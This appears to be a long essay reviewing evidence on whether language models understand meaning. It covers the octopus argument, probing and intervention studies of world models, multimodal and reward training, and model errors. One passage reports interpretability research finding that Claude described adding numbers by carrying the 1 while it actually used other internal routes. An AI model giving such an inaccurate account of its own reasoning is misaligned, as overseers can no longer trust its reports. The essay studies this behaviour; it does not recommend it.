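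The learning claim is harder to refute, because it concerns what text prediction alone can teach. A defender can attribute a chatbot's successes to the human raters, test programs or captioned pictures used later in training, and only results from a base model, trained just to predict text, can rule that out. Even base models have become a less clean test since ChatGPT, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot output, and a model that learns to predict it may pick up some of the effects of post-training indirectly. GPT-3 predates this problem, so its mediocre arithmetic results from 2020 are cleaner evidence about text prediction than a perfect score from a 2026 model.

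### Problems without a published answer

The bear prompt and the sum have been online and much discussed since 2020, so both are very probably in the training data of later models. A good answer to the original wording therefore now proves little.

Examiners can get round this by changing the question. OpenAI's researchers generated random sums and searched the training data for them. Chen and colleagues took public programs, chose inputs for them and ran them to find the right answers. A short input such as 00110 could easily appear in a published example, but a string of 1,002 characters is much less likely to, so the 77.0% is more trustworthy than the 93.0%. An examiner might change the bear question to one about a swarm of bees and a wet bedsheet. Branwen tried only a few prompts, which can't replace a systematic test of that kind on a base model.

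Research problems are a stronger test because they have no published answer for a model to remember. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. They found that several answers first marked wrong were right, and that the model had identified errors in the human solutions. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

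On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

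These results come from systems with extensive post-training, so they are weak evidence about the learning claim. They also concern subjects in which people can write down nearly everything relevant, which they can't do for coconuts. But Bender and Koller can't exclude mathematics for that reason. They chose the sum as a test because they regarded arithmetic as an external world that a system has to connect language to.

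### How the five expectations fared

| Task | GPT-2 in 2019 | Later models | Result for the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three plus five equals" | No correct answer in five | GPT-3 and later base models add much larger numbers | Failed |
| Fighting a bear with sticks | No useful advice | Reasonable advice from GPT-3 after prompting; easy for chatbots | Failed for chatbots; only anecdotes for base models |
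| Output of a program | Not tried | Up to 93% on short inputs | Failed for current models; never tested on code without any stated results |
| Questions about a photograph | Not tried | Chatbots trained on linked text and pictures can answer | Never tested with unlinked text and pictures |
| Translation without paired texts | Not tried | Good translation, but from text that includes translations | No failure predicted; not cleanly tested |

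The untested rows don't count as successes for the critics. A model trained on code with every test and printed result removed might fail, as they expected, but no developer has much reason to build one. If it did fail, the thought experiment would be right about a system that hardly anyone uses.

### What correct answers can show

*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) distinguishes understanding as reliable performance from understanding as having the right kind of inner representation. Its author accepts that enough data and parameters could in theory produce a system that people exchanging messages with it along a wire could not tell from a human, but doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to get there. Koller had denied that a learner with access only to form could become indistinguishable from a human in this way.

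If understanding is reliable performance, then GPT-3 understood two-digit addition well and five-digit addition hardly at all. Most of the critics' opponents would accept that definition, but the critics would not, and they have a precedent for rejecting it. The Winograd schema challenge is a set of sentences like Bender's example about the police and the protestors. Researchers designed it so that word statistics would not be enough to work out whom a pronoun refers to. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, someone at a 2015 symposium asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She said that in that case the challenge "is not the test we thought it was".

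Morgenstern had a point, because other researchers later found accidental clues in the sentences. By 2020, GPT-3 was resolving 88.3% of such pronouns correctly without examples, according to *a survey on GPT-3*. But Michael warns that anyone who always gives Morgenstern's reply has ruled out all possible evidence. Her reply is reasonable when someone can identify the clue that gave the answer away, but much weaker when the only sign of a flaw in the test is that a machine passed it.

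Success on new cases is some evidence about how a system works. The system can't have stored the running total for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so it must be calculating something that depends on the program and the input, but we can't tell from the score what it is calculating. In the contest program, the total after k repetitions of "01" is k(k + 1). A model that works through all 1,002 characters and one that uses the formula to multiply 501 by 502 will both answer 251502 and get the same score if only the output is checked.

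## What has been found inside the models

Researchers have also looked inside networks to find out how they arrive at their answers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gave them a claim to test, that a language model's output is not grounded in "any model of the world". A world model here means an internal representation whose structure matches the situation a text describes and which the network uses. Researchers can show the match with a probe, but to show that the network uses the representation, they have to intervene by deliberately changing the network's activity.

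### A board inferred from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the tiles played, such as C5 or E6. The data contained no description of the grid or of discs changing colour.

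After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained a new network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then recorded the network's activity at many points in many games and trained probes to predict from it whether each tile was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of tiles in new positions, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network.

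This does not yet prove that the model has an internal board. The probes were small neural networks trained on real boards, so they might have worked out the position themselves from a record of the moves. Even if the board was there, the model might not have used it.

An intervention can settle whether the network uses its internal board. Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns the white disc at D5 black. White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. An experimenter keeps the list of moves the same but alters the network's activity until the probe's output for D5 changes from black to white. With a white disc at D5, White's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should shift to these five moves.

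Li and colleagues made 2,000 such changes. Afterwards, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 0.1 moves on average, compared with more than 2.5 without the changes. Half the altered boards could never occur in a legal game, so the network had no stored answer for them.

Linear probes, which can only multiply the numbers in the network's activity by fixed weights and add them up, had at first done badly at telling black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, linear probes identified 99.6% of tiles correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. A linear probe can do very little calculation, so this result makes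 it much less likely that the probe was working out the board itself. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activity at each layer.

However, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. It seems to have simpler rules for crowded positions, alongside an internal representation of the board that still affects its predictions.

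### Programs for a robot on a grid

The Java thought experiment concerned a model trained on code but never shown what code does. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested a version in which the model was shown some of what programs do. The programs were in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turnLeft". The model was trained on 500,000 programs, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but without the steps in between. When given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

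Jin and Rinard probed the network's activity as it generated commands, looking for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Their strongest probe scored 82.3% on these intermediate states. But the activity might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to compute the robot's state from them.

To check, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that "turnRight" might mean "move", and trained new probes to predict where the robot would then be. If the network's activity held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old. The score instead fell from 79.1% to 66.7% for a probe of medium strength, but only from 82.3% to 76.1% for the strongest. The network therefore represented something about what the commands do, but a powerful probe could supply much of the rest. Because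 Jin and Rinard did not alter the network's activity, the experiment is better evidence that the activity matches what the commands do than that the network uses this information.

Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from unit tests if its developer equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's network was not equipped in this way but still learned from examples that worked much like unit tests, which counts against Bender and Koller's condition. The result does not bear on their original case, because every program in the training data came with examples of what it did.

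### Colours, places and dates

Othello-GPT and the Karel network learned from artificial data. Ordinary text is messier but also contains traces of the world's structure. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the arrangement of colour words inside BERT and two similar text-only models with a chart on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. For 18 common colour words, the two arrangements agreed weakly, but more than chance would explain. The best correlations were 0.26 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa, where 1 would be a perfect match.

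A second test used a learned conversion from words to colours and gave much higher scores. But simple counts of which words appear near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the language models' best score of 0.78. Very simple methods can therefore extract some of the structure of colour from text. Søgaard, who co-wrote the study, later argued in reply to the octopus thought experiment that text contains some of this structure.

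Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 base models represent where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model and trained linear probes on the activations to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location on names it had not been trained on. The figure was only 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when books, songs and films were released.

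Gurnee and Tegmark explain how such a map could come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, a probe trained on coordinates could learn where each country lies and place every French town in the middle of France.

They tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. The average error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164 on a scale where random placement scores 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial arrangement, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They also reported finding individual neurons that track location or date, and intervening on them. They describe such maps as only ingredients of a world model, since a map of cities' locations doesn't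 predict what happens in them.

### Rhymes and sums in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot made by Anthropic. They built a partial copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features activated which others in the copy, then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the real model.

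The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a stored link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside this two-step route, but that link can't explain the change to "Sacramento".

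The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the new line ended in that word 70% of the time. A network that produces one word at a time can therefore choose earlier words to suit a later one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead.

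Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model used the same small calculation in quite different texts, which is hard to describe as stitching together remembered sequences.

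Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. Claude had also been post-trained, so the results don't show what training on text prediction alone can produce.

### The streets of Manhattan

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) calls the evidence for world models "inconsistent across domains". Much of the contrary evidence comes from Keyon Vafa and his co-workers, who think that making legal moves is too easy a test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it will almost always make a legal move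 because columns are rarely full.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random wanderings. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and probes usually recovered the taxi's current intersection.

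The researchers then used a stricter test. When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, and a network passed if its predictions reflected this. The network trained on random routes passed about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes 10% of the time. The map the researchers drew from the random-route network's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a much better map.

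The weakness showed in practice when the shortest-route network had to handle detours. It normally produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. They found a similar gap between answers and consistency in GPT-4, which solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a version of the same-state test.

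In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the Manhattan networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. Its activity represented nearly every intersection and most of the streets between them. To test whether the network used this map, they altered its activity to represent the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. The network then predicted the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never predicted that turn without the change, and did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead.

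The network's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become stronger. The network then predicts a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Continually strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

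The other networks did not have a good map to recover:

| Training routes | Intersections that probes could reliably identify | Intersections where moving the taxi usually worked | Journeys without an illegal turn | Success with frequent forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with variations | 17.1% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

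So Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from bad directions that the random-route network had no coherent map, but their doubts about the other networks hold up. The comparison also gives a reason for caution about ordinary language, because people write with purposes, as taxi drivers choose routes, and don't sample evenly from everything that could be said. Vafa's group similarly found much less consistency in an Othello network trained on championship games than in one trained on random games. But the purposeful training sets were also smaller, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference comes from purpose.

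### Orbits with and without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's explanation. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small sample of forces to see how it would predict the remaining forces.

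The network predicted the forces badly. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's predictions found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program recovered Newton's law when it was given predictions from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

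The same paper found that networks trained on Othello and then asked to produce the board often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. It also cites two 2024 studies, one of Othello and one of arithmetic, that found "bags of heuristics", or collections of local rules, instead of a coherent model. Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 fits that description fairly well, though it gives the right answer. Local rules become a problem when none of them covers a new case.

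Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu's group used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and added noise during training. Networks that could refer to 100 past positions then represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and forces less well, while the reverse was true of networks limited to the last two positions.

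The networks with the longer record made better long-range predictions, so judging by accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's model over Newton's. An ellipse is still a correct description of an orbit, and a network that represents one has captured something about planets, though it is less useful for answering questions about forces. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed which quantities the networks' activity contained, but not which ones the networks used.

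These results also weaken an argument the critics' opponents often make, that nothing could predict so well without understanding what it predicts. The orbit network predicted orbits extremely well without anything like Newton's understanding of them. How much a network has to represent depends on its data, its design and what the predictions require.

### From structure to reference and intent

If denying that language models have "any model of the world" means that training on sequences can never produce one, Othello-GPT is a counterexample. Its internal representation of the board matches the real board, and changing that representation changes its moves. The evidence from large language models is more fragmentary, but the experiment that substituted California for Texas shows that Claude, at least, uses some representations of geography. Anyone defending the 2021 sentence would now have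 to say which domains it covers.

Bender and Koller's question about reference remains open. Suppose a dance troupe adopted Othello's rules, using 64 named positions as tiles and dancers who change costume as discs. A list of the dancers' moves would be identical to a list of Othello moves, and the network's internal state would match the stage as well as it matches the board. In most of these studies, the researchers supplied the link to one world by training probes on labelled boards or coordinates. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report matching the features of seven models to the board with up to 99% accuracy without such labels. But the board and the stage have the same structure, so no method that relies on structure alone could distinguish them. Whether the network's state refers to either depends on one's theory of reference, and in particular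 on whether the history of the training data matters.

Of these experiments, the one on rhyming couplets comes closest to finding intent, because the model represents a word in advance and builds a line towards it. This is a kind of plan, and "haphazardly stitching together" describes it badly. But communicative intent also requires intending a reader to grasp something, and a plan to end a line with "rabbit" could exist without that. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also denied that language models have any model of the reader's state of mind. The experiments on boards, streets, orbits and rhymes did not test for one.

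## Models that see images, use tools and learn from reward

Othello-GPT and the Manhattan networks learned only from sequences of tokens, as Bender and Koller's definition of a language model requires, but the leading chatbots of 2026 did not. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), people coined the parrot phrase for the text-prediction stage, when fine-tuning "was in its infancy", and today's models are nothing like the networks it described. This complaint challenges one premise of the octopus argument, that the training data consist only of expressions. Training on images or rewards breaks that premise, but tool use arguably doesn't.

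### Pictures with captions

Suppose a photograph of a coconut on a beach has the caption "a coconut on the sand". A network that has only the words must spread its probability for the second word over "crab", "towel", "coconut" and many others. In multimodal training, the network also receives the photograph, converted into numbers, and can reduce its penalty by learning what distinguishes pictures of coconuts from pictures of crabs. After millions of such pairs, it can tell a coconut from a mango when someone shows it both, which the octopus could not do.

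This network is not a language model in the 2020 sense, and Bender and Koller had welcomed such training data in advance. In "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", Bender accepts that image-and-text models arguably meet the definition of understanding in an "extremely thin" way. But she adds that readers still project their own understanding onto the text, as the 2021 paper argued.

"Thin" is a fair word for the link between a caption and an image file. But thinness is a matter of degree, and the 2020 paper made the absolute claim that a system trained on form had "no way to learn meaning". Bender's point about readers holds for any text, even text from a machine that understood every word, so it is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands but not evidence that it doesn't.

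### Queries and their results

A traveller asks a chatbot whether the 9.40 train has left. The model writes a query to a timetable service, and the surrounding program inserts the reply, perhaps "departed 09:43", into the text the model is continuing. The model then writes that the train left three minutes late, without any change to its parameters.

Bender and Koller define a language model by its training, so a model trained only on text would still be a language model after someone connected it to a train timetable. Salvaggio, who uses the timetable example, grants that access to one makes a model more useful. But he thinks little changes at the level of meaning, because the train's status reaches the model as text, like any other prompt.

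He is right that text from outside is nothing new, since the octopus also received messages that depended on events on the islands. But a tool lets a model choose a question and see the result, so the model can test its guesses, which Bender and Koller thought essential for getting from form to intent. For instance, it can predict what a program will print and then run the program. Unless training follows, the result affects only the current conversation.

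### Code that has to pass its tests

Reward training makes such results permanent. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list, which is the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The developer has two unit tests, which check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2 and that the list 4, 1, 3, 2 gives 2.5.

The model writes eight attempts. Six of them sort the list and return a single middle value, so they give 3 for the second list and fail. The other two average 2 and 3 and pass both tests. A program runs all eight and assigns a reward r of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which makes the average reward 0.25. A common method then changes the parameters θ in proportion to

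Σ (r − 0.25) ∇θ log P(attempt | request),

where the sum runs over the eight attempts and ∇θ gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make an attempt more likely. Passing attempts count with a weight of +0.75 and failing ones with −0.25. In a toy model with only one parameter, the log-odds of averaging the two middle values, a step equal to one eighth of this sum raises the probability of averaging from 25% to about 29%. A real network has billions of parameters, and the same adjustment also affects how it writes other programs.

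During text prediction, the network learns to predict a unit test in a GitHub file like any other text. If the test has 2.5 after the equals sign, the network learns to predict 2.5, and training would push it just as hard towards a wrong number if the file contained one. In reward training, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, however typical the code looks.

Bender and Koller had written that unit tests could give partial grounding to a learner equipped to identify and interpret them. By that standard, the training in this example provides partial grounding. The developer has equipped the network to learn from the tests, although the testing program interprets them and the network receives only a number. The reward depends on the function that the network's program computes, which is how Bender and Koller define a program's meaning. Because the request was in English,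 the training also connects the words "the average of the two middle values" with something a machine does.

"Partial" is accurate, because a function that returned 2 for the first list, 2.5 for the second and nothing for any other list would also pass. One pass or failure conveys at most one bit of information, so the method depends heavily on what the network has already learned from text. The method also works only where a program can check the result. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to human ratings, but no program can test whether A escaped from the bear.

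### The model and the system around it

If a chatbot passes a sum to a calculator, Bender regards the calculator as a separate component behind the same interface, so she doesn't credit the language model with the correct answer. Mitchell similarly distinguishes a language model from a system that contains one in "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 phrase described language models, not systems such as a chatbot with a search engine and a calculator.

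The distinction works well for calculators and timetables, because a developer can disconnect them and leave the network exactly as it was. It doesn't work for reward, because training on the median function changes the same parameters that predict text, so there is nothing to disconnect. Images are an intermediate case, since a developer can remove the part that processes them, but training may have changed the rest of the network as well. Mitchell's distinction therefore rules out some bad objections to the 2021 phrase, but the language model inside a 2026 chatbot is no longer the kind the paper described.

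The phrase is even harder to apply to agents, which carry out long chains of actions with tools. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, published in February, Salvaggio (2026) wrote that "the frame holds" and described agents as parrots stacked into a flock. He acknowledged that producing many outputs and having other agents check them had made the systems more reliable. But he argued that nobody can document the thinking behind code "created without thinking", so people should treat it as untrustworthy until someone has verified it.

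He later gave three reasons in *on flocks* why he no longer used the parrot image for agents. When he defended it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco, he realised that people who hear the phrase "often just stop listening". Mitchell's post made him wonder whether a flock was the right extension of the metaphor. And Bender had criticised his attempt to reclaim the term "AI", so he doubted that he was the best person to defend her work. Bender replied that the phrase's notoriety had something to do with misogyny, and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it.

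Salvaggio still agrees with the original phrase. His one quibble is with "without any reference to meaning", because some fields define meaning in ways that models do refer to. Only the second of his reasons for changing vocabulary concerns how agents work, so the change is weak evidence about whether agents understand.

### What pictures add to word meaning

*Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) tested whether adding pictures to a model's training improves its grasp of words. Part of its motivation was Bender and Koller's argument that text alone leaves words without meaning. It compared two models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT, with text-only variants and found no meaningful difference in how they represented words and sentences. The researchers thought the methods of combining pictures with text might be the reason.

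Later experiments varied the amount of text. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), pictures helped only when the training set was small even compared with a child's experience and gave the models little information about which words occur together. Some models learned less efficiently from pictures with full captions than from pictures with single words. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) used a different training method that made the pictures more useful. At every scale tested, its models beat text-only models at judging which words are related and at predicting the features of things.

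Captions are also poor training text, which complicates comparisons between models trained with and without pictures. BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, had a track for models that also learn from pictures. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), most entries failed to beat the baselines, and the organisers have since abandoned the track. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) separated the effect of pictures from that of captions. Replacing half of the training text with captions, without showing any pictures, lowered one model's score on a grammar test by 5.71 points. Adding the pictures recovered 1.85 points on average, though that gain was uncertain. However, grammar is a matter of form, so people who believe in grounding need not expect pictures to help with it.

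*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports a similar finding, summed up in its title, about knowledge such as that a spaniel is a dog. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a stronger effect. The researchers removed a direction in the networks' activity that links vision and language, then gave the networks text-only problems. The networks did worse on spatial problems but not on logical ones. Learning from pictures had thus changed how they reasoned when no picture was present. In some of the networks, the training had amplified an existing pattern.

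The modest gains are evidence against the idea that text-only models cannot handle word meaning at all. They can't show that such models' words refer to things in the world, because the tests are written and none requires picking out an actual object, such as a coconut.

### Comparing a text network with an image network

Another approach is to train one network on text and another on images, and see whether they end up alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks of different kinds converge on a shared representation of reality. They tested this on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the captions closest to its caption in the text network and the pictures closest to it in the image network, then checked how many of those captions and pictures matched. If each list has ten entries, two unrelated networks would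 agree on about 1% of them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this test captures only coarse structure. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a coconut may be any fruit, while in a collection of millions they should be other coconuts. As the collection grew, agreement collapsed unless the lists of neighbours grew in proportion. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced a fine-grained match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) was somewhat more favourable. It found that text and image networks agreed well on which items are related, both across the whole collection and among close neighbours, but much less on how far apart the items are.

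These findings weaken Søgaard's hope of matching the arrangement of words to the arrangement of things. A coarse match would let the octopus connect "coconut" with fruit in general, but might not let it tell a coconut from a mango.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, attribute the imperfect match between language models and image networks to the training task. They proved that networks trained separately on text and on images arrive at the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. For text, a pair could be two descriptions of the scene. Their text network had 109 million parameters and matched image networks better than any language model they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion. Training by next-token prediction took 42 times as many samples to reach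 the same match.

They call next-token prediction "remarkably inefficient" for this purpose, a weaker claim than Bender and Koller's "no way". But their own method does little to challenge Bender and Koller's argument, because knowing that two texts describe one scene is information beyond form, like the labelled pairs of sentences that the 2020 paper exempted. Someone also has to find the rotation that lines up the words with the pictures.

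### Answering without looking

A model trained on pictures may still ignore them when it answers. Researchers check for this by asking the same questions with the pictures removed. Papers that do this include *KMMMU* (2026), with Korean questions from many disciplines, *VMMU* (2025), with Vietnamese exam questions, and *Seeing without Looking* (2026), with yes-or-no questions.

| Test | System | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
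|---|---|---|---|
| *KMMMU* | Gemini-3-Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| *KMMMU* | GPT-5-Mini | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| *VMMU* | Average of commercial models | 72.7% | 51.5% |
| *Seeing without Looking* | LLaVA, an open model | 94% | 50% |

Guessing would score 25.9% on the Vietnamese questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from the scores with and without pictures, then dividing the score without pictures by the score with them. The result is (51.5 − 25.9) / (72.7 − 25.9), or about 0.55, so more than half of the models' gain over guessing needed no picture. The models ruled out unlikely options and used background knowledge, much as students do. LLaVA, by contrast, answered "no" to every question when it had no picture. It still scored 88% with parts of the pictures blacked out, and 78% with heavier masking.

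*GroupToM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can infer what groups of people in a conversation think and what they will do. Removing the pictures lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points and that of Qwen3 VL-8B, a small open model, by 0.5. The researchers diagnose "severe visual blindness". But people's scores fell by only 4.0 points without the pictures, so the transcripts must contain most of the information needed to answer the questions.

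*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested GPT-4o on possessives such as "mine" and "yours". The model was right 70.3% of the time without a picture but only 26.6% of the time with an unrelated one, so it does not seem to ignore pictures. Multimodal models evidently use pictures but rely on the wording when it is enough, which makes many of these tests poor measures of vision. None of this restores the text-only premise, which concerns what the models were trained on.

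### Reference without shared intent

One could conclude that the octopus argument no longer applies because its premise no longer holds. If so, no kind of task should remain impossible for models because they lack meaning. Their remaining failures should depend on how much relevant training they have had, and should become less common as developers add more, even on tasks that require understanding what a speaker wants.

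A defender of the critics can reply that pictures and rewards connect some words to what they refer to, but the model still lacks shared intent. In her February 2026 lecture, Bender described communication as a joint activity in which people talking face to face can confirm what they have understood and repair misunderstandings. On this view, models should name coconuts correctly but keep failing when the answer depends on what two people jointly know.

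The word "mine" is a good test because what it refers to depends on who is speaking. The study of possessives also covered demonstratives such as "this" and "that", and found that people have more trouble with such words than with ordinary vocabulary, and that multimodal models have even more trouble than people. This fits the defender's prediction, but since people also had trouble, the difference is one of degree. The models tested also included GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of 2026. A better test would measure whether the gap closes in successive models. Another would give a model and a user different ideas of what "the usual report" means, and count how often the model detects the mismatch before the work is done.

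Human ratings favour answers that suit a reader, so they may already push models in this direction. For that reason Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the critics, finds the 2021 paper's denial of "any model of the reader's state of mind" the hardest of its three denials to accept.

The leading systems may still lack shared intent, but critics now have to argue this without the premise that the systems learn only from text. They would also have to say what a model could do that would count as sharing an intent. If nothing could, their view makes no prediction about these tests.

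## Persistent errors as evidence against understanding

Chatbots still make mistakes despite the addition of images, tools and rewards, and critics have used such mistakes as evidence from the start. Bender and Koller cited GPT-2's useless advice about the bear in July 2020, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cited BERT's reliance on accidental clues in March 2021. In November 2024, as The Student Life reported, Bender compared language models to a Magic 8 Ball. Reporters often quote her when a chatbot goes wrong. Her list of press appearances includes an NPR story from February 2023 about an AI that failed at simple rocket science and an Associated Press story from May 2024 about Google's AI and cats on the moon.

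Some complaints about errors have little to do with understanding. In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics* (2026), a researcher at the University at Buffalo writes that ChatGPT turned the university's faculty web pages into "mostly hallucinated garbage". The researcher objects mainly on grounds of labour, energy and unreliable research, and grants that people don't solve a task the same way every time either.

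An error is evidence against understanding only if a system that understood would have been less likely to make it. That depends on what caused the error, and the best-known errors have quite different causes.

### Answers that drift towards familiar text

A network trained to produce likely text ought to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. (Autoregression here means predicting each token from the ones before it.)

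One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, by far the most common on the web, "Well" becomes "Jryy". GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from this shift. When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

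GPT-4's accuracy fell in the same way on other tasks:

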